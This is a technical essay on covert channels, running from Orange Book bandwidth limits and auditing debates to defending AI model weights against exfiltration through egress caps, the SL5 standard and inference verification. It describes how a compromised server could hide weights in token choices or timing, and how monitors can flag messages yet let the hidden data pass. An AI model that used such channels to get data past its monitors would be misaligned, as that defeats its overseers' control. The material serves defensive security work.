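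Rounding the sending times to a fixed grid left about a fifth of the channel's capacity, because the gaps between messages still varied. With a one-second grid, messages 0.7 seconds apart land on different grid points more often than messages 0.3 seconds apart. Paced release, which spaces messages at least one fixed interval apart, reduced the measured leak to zero. Metere also offers random delays as a less demanding option, but says they reduce the capacity without eliminating it.

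The result of zero holds if an agent sends messages fast enough to keep the queue full. An agent that sometimes stays silent for a whole interval could still signal one bit per interval, unless the monitor fills the silence with dummy messages. Metere includes this cover traffic but leaves it off by default, and accepts that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send anything. Paced release is also off by default because it slows interactive agents.

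Regular timing also doesn't prevent a sender from hiding information in the content of messages. *AgenticOS* (2026) proposes an operating system for agents that groups their external requests into fixed time windows and pads their outputs to fixed sizes. An agent could still send information by choosing between two equally good summaries, so the design aims to make covert channels slow and easy to monitor rather than eliminate them.

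### What an audit log can show

A system can leave a channel unchanged but record its use, relying on the threat of discovery to deter people from using it. This works only if someone reads the log. Gligor notes that the Orange Book requires systems to be able to audit covert storage channels, but does not require anyone to audit them.

A log can show that two programs may have used a channel, and roughly how fast, but usually not what they sent. The sender can encrypt the secret first, which makes it look like random noise. An auditor who sees a program repeatedly filling and freeing the inode table cannot tell whether it is leaking a key or sending nothing meaningful, unless the stream is all 0s or all 1s, which is clearly not a message.

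Innocent programs use the same system calls as covert channels. In the inode table channel, both the sender and the receiver open files, as almost every program does. An ordinary log records which process made the call, which file it named, their labels and whether the call succeeded, but not which internal variable the call changed or revealed. A "table full" error may identify the receiver, but a successful call could come from the sender, the receiver or an innocent program.

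Adding the variables to the log helps, but an attacker can still disguise a message by spreading it over several channels. On Trusted Xenix, for example, the receiver can infer from a file table error that an inode was free, because the system checks for a free inode first. The auditor sees an error on the file table channel while the attacker reads a bit from the inode channel. If the auditor examines each channel separately, both may appear to carry only constant noise. Shieh and Gligor found ways to detect this on Secure Xenix, but their methods require logging still more information.

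Many timing channels leave nothing useful to record. Two programs that signal through the memory bus only read and write their own memory, and logging every memory access would be impractical. Logs work best on noiseless storage channels, such as the upgraded directory, where a long run of failed deletions would stand out. Gligor suggests that auditing these channels could push attackers towards noisier ones, such as process identifiers, which are harder to audit correctly. An auditor is more likely to catch a leak that lasts for hours than one that ends in minutes.

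Detection alone does not stop a leak. By default, Metere's monitor logs but does not block messages that hide data in their spacing, punctuation or choice of words. In tests, it flagged every such message and let all the hidden data through. The tests counted only messages with hidden data, so they did not measure how often the monitor flags messages without it.

### Delay for users against leakage

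Fixed-interval release makes the trade-off between leakage and delay easy to calculate. The system sends at most one reply of fixed size every T seconds, and sends nothing if no reply is ready. An observer learns at most one bit per interval, whether a reply came, so the timing leak is at most 1/T bits per second. A reply that becomes ready at a random moment waits T/2 seconds on average if no others are ahead of it. Limiting the leak to 1 bit per second therefore delays each such reply by half a second on average, and limiting it to 0.1 bits per second delays it by five seconds. Sending dummy replies when no real ones are ready would remove the timing leak at either setting, but users would still wait as long.

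A system can reduce this slowdown by delaying only the replies that an attacker is likely to need. *Mirage* (2026) does this for servers that run language models. These servers can store their work on one prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins with the same text. The faster reply can reveal to one user what another has asked. In a test with a small model, making every reuse take as long as a fresh calculation raised the response time from about 44 milliseconds to 476. By default, Mirage allows one access to the stored work without delay, which kept ordinary responses at 44 milliseconds. Allowing two or three such accesses made responses no faster, while the theoretical exposure grew in proportion to the number allowed.

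## The Orange Book's limits in bits per second and the arguments over them

Slowing a covert channel reduces system performance, so a designer needs to know how slow the channel must be. The Orange Book, the US Defense Department's criteria for rating the security of computer systems, gives figures for this in a short chapter called *A Guideline on Covert Channels*. The Department published the book in 1983 and made it a Department standard in December 1985. *DoD Standard 5200.28*, a summary of the differences between the two editions, lists no change to that chapter.

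### The three figures

The Department wrote the chapter to give developers an idea of how fast a "high" rate is. Its figures of 100, 1 and 0.1 bits per second divide channels into four bands:

| Rate of the channel | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Above 100 bits per second | A system that holds sensitive data at several levels should not contain it | Many computer terminals ran at about 100 bits per second |
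| 1 to 100 bits per second | Remove or slow it if the system can still perform acceptably, and be able to audit it | Removing every such channel may be impractical |
| 0.1 to 1 bit per second | Accept it in most settings, but be able to audit it where possible | Slowing it further could cost a lot, while auditing it need not slow the system |
| Below 0.1 bits per second | None | None |

The Department thought it inappropriate to call a system secure if data could leak from it as fast as some commonly used device normally output data. At 8 bits per character, 100 bits per second is 12.5 characters per second, roughly the speed of a teletype and of Mullen's channel at MIT. But the speed of a terminal has no connection with how much data an attacker wants, and terminals soon got faster. By 1993 Gligor was calling terminals of that speed "old". His guide adds that users can type at about the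 same rate, but that would be around 150 words per minute, which is faster than most people type.

The Department settled on 1 bit per second because it believed that every multilevel system has some slow channels "deeply ingrained in the system design", and that slowing them further could be very expensive. It wanted logs of any channel above 0.1 bits per second so that administrators could detect and deal with a significant leak, but it did not explain why it chose 0.1 rather than, say, 0.01.

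On Secure Xenix, the upgraded directory channel carries 0.74 bits per second, which would be acceptable in most settings, though the system should be able to audit it. The inode table channel, at 47.6 bits per second, falls between the acceptable and high ranges. Many channels in newer hardware, such as the one through a processor's front end, far exceed the Orange Book's threshold for high bandwidth, 100 bits per second.

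Gligor's summary of the guideline is stricter than its wording. He says designers should eliminate every channel above 0.1 bits per second where possible, and slow those that remain to 1 bit per second or less. The Orange Book recommends only the ability to audit channels between 0.1 and 1 bit per second.

### What each class required

None of these figures appears in the requirements a system had to meet for a rating. The Orange Book's classes run from D, the lowest, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1, and each class includes the requirements of the classes below it. Systems had to enforce labels from B1 upwards, but developers did not have to look for covert channels until B2.

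| Class | What the developer had to do about covert channels |
|---|---|
| B1 and below | Nothing |
| B2 | Search thoroughly for storage channels and measure or estimate the maximum rate of each. Make the system able to audit events that an attacker might use to exploit them. Document the results, the trade-offs in restricting the channels, and the rates of storage channels that auditing cannot detect. Test any method used to slow them. |
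| B3 | Extend the search and the rate estimates to timing channels. Make the system alert an administrator immediately when security events pass a threshold, and act to stop them if they continue. |
| A1 | Use formal methods in the analysis, although informal ones are allowed for identifying timing channels. Justify leaving any known channel in the system. |

A developer could therefore find a storage channel of 1,000 bits per second, document it, make it auditable and still meet the written requirements for B2. Gligor confirms that rated systems may contain channels faster than 1 bit per second. His guide places the limits "outside the purview" of the criteria and leaves them to accreditors, the officials who approve a system for use at a particular site. This fits the rating process, in which evaluators could rate a product without knowing which sites would use it. According to *DoD Standard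 5200.28*, the 1985 edition added a sentence making the approving officials "ultimately responsible" for specifying the security of the systems they accredit.

Even specialists mistook the guideline for a rule. Proctor and Neumann wrote in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (1992) that a B2 design must avoid all storage channels above 1 bit per second.

The audit requirement was also narrower than the guideline and covered only storage channels, even at B3 and A1. The guideline recommended the ability to audit any covert channel above 0.1 bits per second, where possible. Many timing channels in shared hardware leave nothing useful to log, so a broader requirement might have been impossible to meet.

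The requirements and the guideline deal with one channel at a time. Fifty channels of 0.09 bits per second would need no auditing, but an attacker who could use them all in parallel could send 4.5 bits per second. This attack may work especially well on channels that a designer has slowed with delays, because while one process waits for a delayed error message, another can use a different channel.

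### Satellite images and session keys

Gligor concedes that the figures of 0.1 and 1 bit per second are "not justified based on any specific policy". He defends them on the grounds that restricting channels may reduce performance and that 1 bit per second is acceptable in most environments, but the second reason only restates the conclusion. He argues that nobody can choose the right limits while designing or evaluating a system, because the threat depends on what data the system will hold and how people will use it.

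One site processes satellite images of crops. Each image has 512 × 512 pixels of 8 bits, and a job includes up to 10,000 images. The system has a covert channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the guideline's "high" rate. The time to leak one image is:

512 × 512 × 8 / 10,000 = 2,097,152 / 10,000 ≈ 210 seconds

An attacker would get about 17 images in an hour, which is less than 0.2% of the job. Gligor considers this threat negligible because the attacker would have to run the channel for a long time to get much of the data, and an auditor reading the logs would very probably notice. He concludes that a channel of 10,000 bits per second or more could be acceptable at this site.

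The other site generates encryption keys of 64 bits, each of which lasts for a login session of 8 hours. The system may encrypt the keys when it stores them, but programs have to use them in readable form, so a Trojan horse can get at them. Through a channel of 0.1 bits per second, a key leaks in:

64 / 0.1 = 640 seconds

The leak takes just under 11 minutes, which leaves the attacker more than 7 hours to use the key. An auditor also has little chance of catching such a short leak. Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second for this site, because a key would then take longer to leak than the session lasts.

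The table applies the same arithmetic to all the rates in question.

| Rate in bits per second | One 64-bit key | One image | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 8.9 hours | 33 years | 330,000 years |
| 0.1 | 11 minutes | 8 months | 6,600 years |
| 1 | 64 seconds | 24 days | 660 years |
| 100 | 0.6 seconds | 5.8 hours | 6.6 years |
| 10,000 | 0.006 seconds | 3.5 minutes | 24 days |

The details of both cases are open to question. The argument about the images works only if they are roughly equal in value. If one image shows something important, a Trojan horse can pick it out and send it in three and a half minutes. Gligor accepts a version of this point, noting that information about the source of the images may be more sensitive than the images themselves and that trusted software may have to process it separately.

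His reliance on auditors is also awkward, because he raises the lower of his two limits to 10,000 bits per second, and the policy he describes doesn't require storage channels below that limit to be auditable. A site that followed this advice might have no log that would show the leak.

For an encryption key, 0.002 bits per second is still too fast. By the end of the session, the attacker would have 57.6 of the 64 bits, leaving fewer than a hundred possible keys to try. After only four hours, about 40 billion would remain, which a modern computer can search quickly. An attacker who has recorded the encrypted messages may also be willing to wait until the session ends. To protect these keys, the site would need a much lower limit or a way to keep them out of the reach of ordinary programs.

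These problems strengthen Gligor's main point. The limits he proposed for the two sites already differ by a factor of five million, and correcting the limit for keys would widen the gap. Moskowitz and Kang's small message criterion, published the following year, would let each site state its limit in terms of the message it needs to protect.

How much covert channel bandwidth is acceptable depends on who could receive the leaked data as well as on the data itself. Gligor thinks channels of 1,000 to 10,000 bits per second might be acceptable in a B2 system that processes only secret and top secret information, if nothing can leak below secret. Everyone who could receive the leak would then have some clearance. The same rates might be unacceptable in an A1 system that handles a wider range of levels.

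A faster channel does not always pose a greater threat. Gligor puts the processor-scheduling channels at 5 to 300 bits per second on workstations of the time, but considers them much harder to use than the upgraded-directory channel, because an attacker has little control over the scheduler and background programs add noise. A designer following a policy based only on rates would address the scheduling channels first.

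### The objection that slow leaks are still leaks

Proctor and Neumann, of the research institute SRI International, rejected the idea of an acceptable rate for most systems. They doubted that many security officers worry about how quickly data leaks but not about whether it leaks. In their view, the guideline's acceptance of channels under 1 bit per second might simply be a concession to "the sorry state of the art".

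They gave two examples in which a compromise is "postponed but not prevented". In the first, a channel is so noisy that it carries only a millionth of a bit of usable information per second. An attacker who wants the answer to a secret yes-or-no question would get it after almost twelve days. In the second, a channel carries one bit every thousand seconds, and a quarter of the bits arrive wrong. The attacker can have the answer sent repeatedly and believe whichever version arrives more often, which takes about five hours for 99% confidence.

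On this view, adding noise and delays only makes attackers wait longer for answers than legitimate users do. Proctor and Neumann suspected that designers were counting on attackers to lose patience and bribe or blackmail someone with a clearance instead. Some designers also left channels open because they could not find a practical way to close them. This makes sense only if a channel that is hard to remove is also hard to use, an assumption Proctor and Neumann called "clearly fallacious".

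They did accept covert channels in some circumstances:

- Every user has clearance for all the data on the system, so a malicious user can read it directly.
- Trained reviewers have checked every program for Trojan horses, and the system has no compiler or other tool with which users could create new programs. Even then, some channels need no Trojan horse. For example, a user may be able to tell how busy the system is at a higher level, and at some sites that is itself secret.
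- The data is secret for only a short time, as with some tactical military information, and the channel is too slow to deliver it before then.
- The site can put a price on all its data, and exploiting the channels would cost an attacker more than the data is worth, or removing them would cost the site too much.

Only the last two can depend on a channel's rate. Proctor and Neumann thought it foolish, and perhaps illegal, to put a price on data classified to protect national security. A company can price its own data more easily, although the price may not include the harm a stolen model could do to other people.

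### A separate processor for each label

Proctor and Neumann traced most covert channels to systems that allocate resources according to current demand. Giving each label a fixed share of resources would close these channels but waste any part of a share that went unused, so Proctor and Neumann described two less wasteful alternatives.

In delayed allocation, a high program may borrow resources that low programs are not using, provided that the low programs cannot detect it. The system must return borrowed resources as soon as a low program requests them. If it cannot do this instantly, it must make low programs wait just as long for resources that have not been borrowed. In manual allocation, shares change only in response to user actions that programs cannot fake. For example, the system could divide processor time according to how many users have logged in at each label, if each login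 goes through a path that untrusted software cannot imitate.

Avoiding every covert channel on a shared processor would require applying such methods to the processor's time, its memory, the memory bus and everything inside the operating system's kernel. Proctor and Neumann doubted that anyone could do this in a practical, general-purpose machine. They proposed building systems from processors that each handle only one label. In the running example, the company would have separate "weights" and "general" servers, so programs with different labels would never share a processor.

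The "weights" servers still need to read "general" data, such as test questions. For this purpose Proctor and Neumann sketched a disk drive that serves several labels on a fixed timetable:

1. Each period in the timetable belongs to one label, for example "general".
2. If the "general" servers run out of requests before the period ends, the drive may serve the "weights" servers for the rest of it.
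3. Before the period ends, the drive moves its arm to a position fixed in advance.

The "weights" servers use only time that the "general" servers have given up, and they cannot leave the disk arm in a position that carries a message, which removes the disk-arm channel. The drive would be slow, so it would hold only copies. A program on the "general" side would put each new version of a file there, and a program on the "weights" side would check for new versions and copy them to an ordinary fast disk. Researchers evaluating the model would sometimes have to use a slightly outdated set of test questions.

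Other functions would be impaired more. Sending data upwards raises the same problem with acknowledgements as Moskowitz and Kang's payroll database. The system can avoid it by reserving enough space for every possible transfer, but this wastes space. Keeping related files at different labels consistent also becomes harder.

The most serious difficulty is releasing data from a high label to a lower one, for example when the company wants to publish a test score. Proctor and Neumann considered every such release a use of a covert channel, because a Trojan horse may hide other data in it. They wanted a person to perform some critical step by hand, which would prevent fully automatic releases. But that person might not notice a message hidden in the last few digits of a score.

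Giving each label its own processors is practical when there are only a few labels. Military systems can have hundreds, because every combination of compartments makes a new one. Proctor and Neumann suggested grouping labels so that each user has clearance for either all or none of a group, and giving each group its own processors. Covert channels within a group would then be harmless. In the worst case, n clearances that do not include one another produce 2ⁿ − 1 groups. Ten could produce 1,023, although most would probably never hold data.

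### Whether anyone has to accept slow channels

The guideline answers this kind of objection by stating that no practical multilevel system can be free of slow channels. Lampson, Lipner, and Moskowitz and Kang reached similar conclusions. The later tests of divided caches and of time protection support these conclusions for machines that run programs with different labels on the same processor, because some leakage remained with both techniques.

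Proctor and Neumann wrote that a general-purpose processor shared between labels "seems doomed to have some covert channels". But they disagreed with the guideline's premise that labels had to share processors. They pointed out that processors were rapidly getting cheaper and that separating labels might reduce efficiency only slightly or not at all.

The strength of this argument depends on the site. A company with two labels and jobs that fill whole servers loses little by giving each label its own servers. The main loss is that "general" jobs cannot use idle "weights" servers, and idle GPUs are expensive. A site with many labels and small jobs would lose much more. Proctor and Neumann also admitted that nobody had tried to build their disk drive and that they were not certain it could be built without covert channels. Their design would remove the fast channels through shared processors,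 but it does not show that a useful system can have no channels at all.

Their case against slow channels is strongest for the data in their own examples. Even a millionth of a bit per second is too fast when the secret is a single bit. They also claimed that a clever attacker can "generally compromise classified information with even the narrowest covert channel". This is wrong for large amounts of data, because a slow channel can delay the leak for so long that it is effectively prevented. At 0.1 bits per second, Gligor's 10,000 images would take 6,600 years to leak.

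Proctor and Neumann make an exception for short-lived data because a slow channel is tolerable if the data stops being secret before it has all leaked. They did not mention that the same reasoning applies to a large collection of data, which takes longer to leak. Relying on size is less secure, however, because an attacker may need only a small part of the collection, such as a single important image.

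### What replaced the Orange Book

The Department of Defense directive *Information Assurance (IA)*, dated 24 October 2002, cancelled the Orange Book and the earlier directive that had required the whole Department to use it.

Many governments now use the Common Criteria, an international standard, to evaluate products. Common Criteria (2022) contains a catalogue of security requirements, many with blanks. Someone who writes the requirements for a type of product, or for one particular product, selects entries from the catalogue and fills in the blanks. Common Criteria (2025) corrects and interprets the 2022 edition.

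The catalogue covers covert channels under the name "illicit information flows", in its family of requirements on information flow control. A writer can require a product to limit the capacity of certain illicit flows, to eliminate some types and limit others, to have none at all, or to monitor those that exceed a certain capacity. Wherever a requirement refers to a capacity, the catalogue leaves the figure for the writer to fill in. The writer could enter the Orange Book's 1 bit per second or a figure a thousand times higher or lower, or could leave these requirements out.

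US government agencies also use SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Control SC-31, reproduced in SPARTA's database of threats to spacecraft (*SC-31*), calls for an organisation to look for potential covert storage channels, timing channels or both, and to estimate the maximum bandwidth of each. This resembles the B2 and B3 requirements, although the organisation can choose to examine only one type.

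csf.tools' *SC-31* lists three optional additions to the control in the current revision, the fifth. An organisation can test some of the channels to see which are exploitable, reduce their maximum bandwidth, or measure their bandwidth on the system in use. The second addition is closest to the Orange Book's guideline, but it refers to "organization-defined values" instead of giving figures. According to the page, none of NIST's baselines, the standard sets of controls for different kinds of system, includes this addition, so an agency that starts from a baseline must choose to add it.

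NIST still agrees with the Orange Book on whether designers can remove every channel. According to its guidance, as given in myctrl.tools' *SC-31(2) Maximum Bandwidth*, completely eliminating covert channels, especially timing channels, "is usually not possible without significant performance impacts". NIST recommends covert channel analysis for multilevel systems and for systems that hold export-controlled information and connect to outside networks. A company that keeps a checkpoint on networked machines might therefore have reason to use SC-31 even if it doesn't consider them a multilevel system.

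Neither the Common Criteria nor SC-31 sets a rate, so each organisation now chooses its own, as Gligor wanted. But SC-31 gives no method for choosing a rate, and a company could use Gligor's examples to defend either 0.002 or 10,000 bits per second.

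## How long a checkpoint takes to leak, and limits on outbound data

A company that wants to protect a checkpoint has more information to use than Gligor's two examples provide. The file is very large, and an attacker cannot run the model with only half of it. The company can decide how long the file has to stay secret, then use its size to calculate how much leakage to allow.

### The transfer time

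The time to leak a file is its length in bits divided by the rate:

T = 8S / (k·r)

- T is the time in seconds.
- S is the size of the file in bytes, and the 8 converts it to bits.
- k is the compression factor, or how many times smaller the attacker makes the file before sending it.
- r is the total rate, in bits per second, of all the channels the attacker uses.

Compressing a checkpoint before sending it proportionally reduces the time it takes to leak. The table gives the times for a one-terabyte (10¹²-byte) checkpoint.

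| Total rate in bits per second | Uncompressed | With k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250,000 years | 25,000 years |
| 100 | 2,500 years | 250 years |
| 10,000 | 25 years | 2.5 years |
| 1 million | 93 days | 9 days |
| 1 billion | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |

The first two rates are the Orange Book's limits, and they are far stricter than necessary for a file this large. The inode table channel on the PS/2 would take about 5,300 years to leak an uncompressed terabyte, and the channel between separate GPUs on a 2026 server would take about 5,100 years at 50 bits per second. But some other hardware channels are much too fast. The NVLink channel on Google Cloud would take about three and a half years, and the channel through an Intel processor's front end would take less than six days.

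To turn the formula into a limit, the company has to pick a deadline. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, point out that a leak lasting months or years may deliver a model that is no longer valuable. Suppose the checkpoint is worth stealing for one year and the attacker can compress it tenfold. Then the total rate must stay below:

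r = 8S / (k·T) = 8 × 10¹² / (10 × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 25,000 bits per second

This limit applies to the total across all channels on all the machines that hold the checkpoint. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of an attacker who compromises 10,000 servers and has each one send a different ten-thousandth of the weights. To keep the total below 25,000 bits per second, the company would have to limit each server to 2.5 bits per second. For a large enough cluster, the limit per machine is therefore back in the range of the Orange Book's figures, which the Defense Department chose for unrelated reasons.

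### Permitted output as the widest path

So far in the running example, only an occasional test score has had to leave the "weights" side. Now suppose the company sells access to its model. The servers that answer customers need the checkpoint in memory, and they have to send text to anyone who pays. Lampson called such outputs legitimate channels, and the company cannot close them without shutting down the service.

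Rinberg and colleagues consider a one-terabyte model whose servers handle 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day. That is about 93 million bits per second, nearly six times the rate of the front-end channel and about 3,700 times the limit of 25,000 bits per second. An attacker who could fill all of this traffic with weights could copy the whole model in a day without a covert channel.

Raw weights would look nothing like answers to customers, so a careful attacker would hide them in ordinary text, which is called steganography. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible token, and the server picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "big" and "large" are equally likely, a compromised server can pick "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1, and an accomplice posing as a customer can read the bit from the answer.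 According to Rinberg and colleagues, steganographic schemes for language models can carry almost as many bits as the text's entropy, a measure of how random the token choices are.

Simple filters do not help much. One kind searches for suspicious patterns, such as long strings of digits. Another uses a second language model to measure how predictable the text is, and flags answers that are too unpredictable. Neither would flag an answer for using "large" in place of "big".

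Hiding the weights in text slows the attacker down. If each six-character word, counting the space, carries one hidden bit, a terabyte would take 48 days to leave instead of one, which is still much less than the year the company wanted.

### From upload limits to egress controls

An egress limit caps how much data of any kind may leave a protected environment per unit of time. Its advantage over covert channel analysis is that it bounds how much any program can send over the outgoing link, including a program no analyst has thought of.

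Ryan Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research, 2024) proposes a strong version of an outbound limit, which caps the total data that the servers send over a model's whole life. If the cap were smaller than the checkpoint, even an attacker with complete control of the servers could not get the weights out over the network.

Whether this can work depends on how much text the model has to write. Greenblatt argued that a developer's best model would probably generate roughly as many tokens as it has parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), because a developer who expected to generate far more would do better to spend more on training a better model. He was very unsure of this ratio and said the total output might exceed the size of the model by a few orders of magnitude.

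Greenblatt also listed ways to send less data. The servers don't have to send back the customer's prompt or the model's intermediate reasoning. They can also compress the answers by using a weaker model, whose theft would matter less, on both sides of the boundary. Where the weaker model can predict what the stronger one will write, the servers have to send almost nothing. He thought this might reduce the output a hundredfold.

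At 1,000 gigabytes a day, the servers in Rinberg and colleagues' example would send 365 terabytes in a year. A hundredfold reduction would leave 3.65 terabytes, which is still more than the one-terabyte model. The limit would be useful even so, because an attacker would have to take over more than a quarter of the remaining output for a whole year without anyone noticing. Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force attackers to break into the building, and a 60% chance that they would be a useful line of defence without giving strong guarantees.

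In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had put "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls around the computing environments that hold its model weights. The controls were part of the stricter protections it introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes most of the other measures as established good practice, but calls this one "experimental".

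Anthropic's controls rely on detection as well as on delay. Because the weights are so large, moving them quickly takes an unusual amount of bandwidth, which security systems can detect and block. Anthropic hoped eventually to set the limits so low that even an attacker who had compromised much of the rest of its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed. The work had already forced it to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. It also saw the controls as a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, in case that became necessary.

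When a company relies on detection, T in the formula is the time until someone notices the leak and stops it, which may be much shorter than the model's useful life. For a one-terabyte checkpoint with tenfold compression, a company that needs 30 days to detect and stop a leak could allow about 300,000 bits per second, and one that needs a day could allow about 9 million, which is a tenth of the customer traffic in the example. An attacker who replaces ordinary answers with ones that carry hidden data may not increase traffic, in which case monitoring bandwidth alone would not detect the leak.

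The controls were still in place in 2026. In its risk report that February, Anthropic listed them first among ten notable measures and wrote that they make theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. This claim is more modest than the 2025 goal. Neither the 2025 report nor the February report's appendix on weight security gives a rate.

ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a security blog, found egress limits among ten controls again. Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders cannot tell whether the egress limits have a known weakness.

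Anthropic also limits which attackers the whole programme is meant to stop. The programme covers criminals, hacktivists, corporate spies and insiders without access to the systems that process weights. It excludes governments that specifically target the company and insiders who have that access or can request it. These excluded insiders are the people best placed to write the sending program for a covert channel, and they would include the researcher in the running example, who runs jobs labelled "weights".

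### A hard cap in the SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter version for the kind of attacker that Anthropic excludes. Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 RAND Corporation report, means protection that could plausibly stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable state hackers. The standard is a preliminary draft, written as additions to NIST's SP 800-53, the catalogue that contains SC-31.

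The draft puts the weights in what it calls Weight Enclaves. These are isolated networks containing only the systems that need direct access to the model, such as those that train and run it. Each enclave sits in a single building and runs only approved software. A larger research network surrounds the enclaves and has no connection to the outside world. This arrangement resembles Proctor and Neumann's separate processors for each label.

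Control SC-7(10), on preventing exfiltration, limits how much data may leave across this boundary. Hardware enforces the cap, so an attacker who has taken over all the software still cannot exceed it. Thiergart and colleagues also call for traffic monitoring and searches for steganography, but they want the cap to work "even if attempts go undetected", whereas Anthropic's 2025 controls depend on someone detecting the theft.

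The control comes with an explicit assumption, that the models are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Where this is false, the draft says that the organisation needs other controls. It suggests several ways to make the assumption true:

- Put systems that exchange a lot of data with the model inside the enclave.
- Remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave.
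- Combine results inside the enclave and send out only a summary.
- Have the protected model write high-level plans for experiments, and let weaker models outside carry them out.

The draft gives no figure for the cap. Under the draft, organisations set their own based on the size of their models and the threats they face, and the SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* lists the specific thresholds as unsettled. The formula gives an idea of what they might be. A cap of 25,000 bits per second allows 270 megabytes out a day, or about 135,000 messages at Rinberg and colleagues' average of 2 kilobytes per message. That could be enough for a research staff of several thousand people. The public service in Rinberg and colleagues' example would send 500 million messages a day.

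The assumption is therefore reasonable for a model that a company uses only internally, but false for one with a large public service. Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider internal models. Their primary case is a company close to automating its own AI research, when they expect a model's research to be worth more than the answers the company sells from it. Even so, a company with thousands of AI agents working inside an enclave might find 270 megabytes a day restrictive.

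Training is harder to fit under a cap. Companies may want to train one model at several sites at once, which requires the sites to exchange large amounts of data. The draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves and requires any data above the cap to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may make such training infeasible. Their only suggestion, which they call speculative, is to synchronise the sites once a day by carrying storage devices between them.

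### Checking answers by computing them again

A cap on outbound data low enough to protect the checkpoint would shut down a busy public service. Rinberg and colleagues instead try to limit how much hidden data the service's answers can carry.

In this threat model, the attacker fully controls the inference server, the machine that runs the model, and can put anything in its answers. An outside accomplice can send any prompts. The defender still controls a gateway that all messages pass through and a separate verification server with a trusted copy of the model. The attacker cannot predict which answers the defender will check.

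The check works because the server's random choices are not truly random. They come from a generator that always produces the same sequence of numbers when it starts from the same seed. The procedure has four steps:

1. The gateway records each prompt, the answer and the seed in a log that nobody can secretly alter.
2. The verification server picks some of these records at random.
3. It runs the trusted model on the prompt and the answer together. This gives the probabilities at every position in one pass, with considerably less work than writing the answer took.
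4. It uses the seed to work out which token an honest server would have picked at each position, and compares this with the token in the answer.

If "big" and "large" are equally likely, the seed determines which one an honest server writes. A compromised server that chooses between them to send a secret will write the other word about half the time.

Honest servers do not match perfectly either. Computers round the results of their calculations, and the rounding depends on the order in which a GPU adds numbers, which can change with the number of customers. This occasionally changes which token the model chooses. In Rinberg and colleagues' experiments, about 2% of tokens could vary in this way. The verification server therefore estimates how likely honest rounding is to have produced each token, and flags only the unlikely ones.

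An attacker can still use that tolerance to leak data by choosing among the tokens that would pass the check. If n tokens would pass at some position, the choice carries at most log₂ n bits, which is zero when only one would pass. Unlike a typical covert channel capacity, the sum of these figures over an answer is an upper limit for any way of encoding data in the tokens.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the check on four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 30 billion parameters. They generated up to 500 tokens for each of 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check reduced the information an attacker could send to less than 0.5%.

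The paper gives conflicting figures for the false-positive rate, the share of honest output that the check wrongly flags. The abstract puts it below 10⁻², or 1%, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻² percent, or 0.01%. The check judges one token at a time, so an honest answer of 500 tokens would contain about five false alarms at the higher rate, while only about one such answer in twenty would contain any at the lower rate. At either rate, a busy service would produce too many false alarms for people to examine individually. The company would have to look for customers or machines with unusually many flags, and Rinberg and colleagues leave each company to decide how.

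The paper's main estimate is that the check extends the theft of a one-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200 days. This requires traffic of 1,000 gigabytes a day, but the paper gives the figure as "1000Gb", which normally means gigabits. At 1,000 gigabits (125 gigabytes) a day, the theft would take eight days even without the check.

With that correction the arithmetic is right, but 200 days may not be long enough. Half a percent of 93 million bits per second is about 460,000 bits per second, still about eighteen times the limit of 25,000. Rinberg and colleagues treat the weights as incompressible, but an attacker who could compress them tenfold would need only 20 days. The starting figure of one day also assumes that every bit of traffic carries weights. The check would slow an attacker who already had to write natural text by a factor of less than 200.

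The leak would be smaller if the accomplice did not know the seeds. Rinberg and colleagues prove a tighter limit for this case, if the attacker has little time to search for answers that can hide more data. If 2% of positions allow two tokens and the rest allow one, the limit is just over 0.02 bits per token. Leaking a terabyte would then take nearly 400 trillion tokens. They caution that real answers may not fit this pattern, and that an attacker could look for prompts that allow more choice of tokens. They used ordinary prompts in their experiments, so they did not measure how much an attacker could gain this way.

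Checking a small sample can catch a careless attacker. If 1% of the 500 million daily messages in the example carried data that the check could detect, the company could expect to find a thousand of them by recomputing about 0.02% of a day's traffic.

The check covers the words of an answer but not when it arrives. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the attacker has no timing or other side channel, but a real attacker who controls the server could send extra bits by delaying its answers. To limit this, the company would need something like a gateway that releases answers at fixed intervals. It would also have to adapt the check if its servers used speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts text and a large one verifies it, because the experiments covered only ordinary decoding.

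### Channels that bypass the network

An egress limit counts only the data that goes through the link. Computers also emit radio waves, draw varying amounts of power and make sounds, and an attacker can signal through any of these. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, surveys such channels in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) and argues for tolerating a few kilobits per second of leakage instead of trying to eliminate the channels.

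MIRI considers a hypothetical international agreement on AI rather than theft. Inspectors would monitor a data centre's network cables to check what its chips are doing. The adversary is the data centre's owner, possibly a government, who may have hidden transmitters inside the servers to get data past the monitors.

The case for tolerance comes from the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the capacity of a noisy channel:

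C = B × log₂(1 + SNR)

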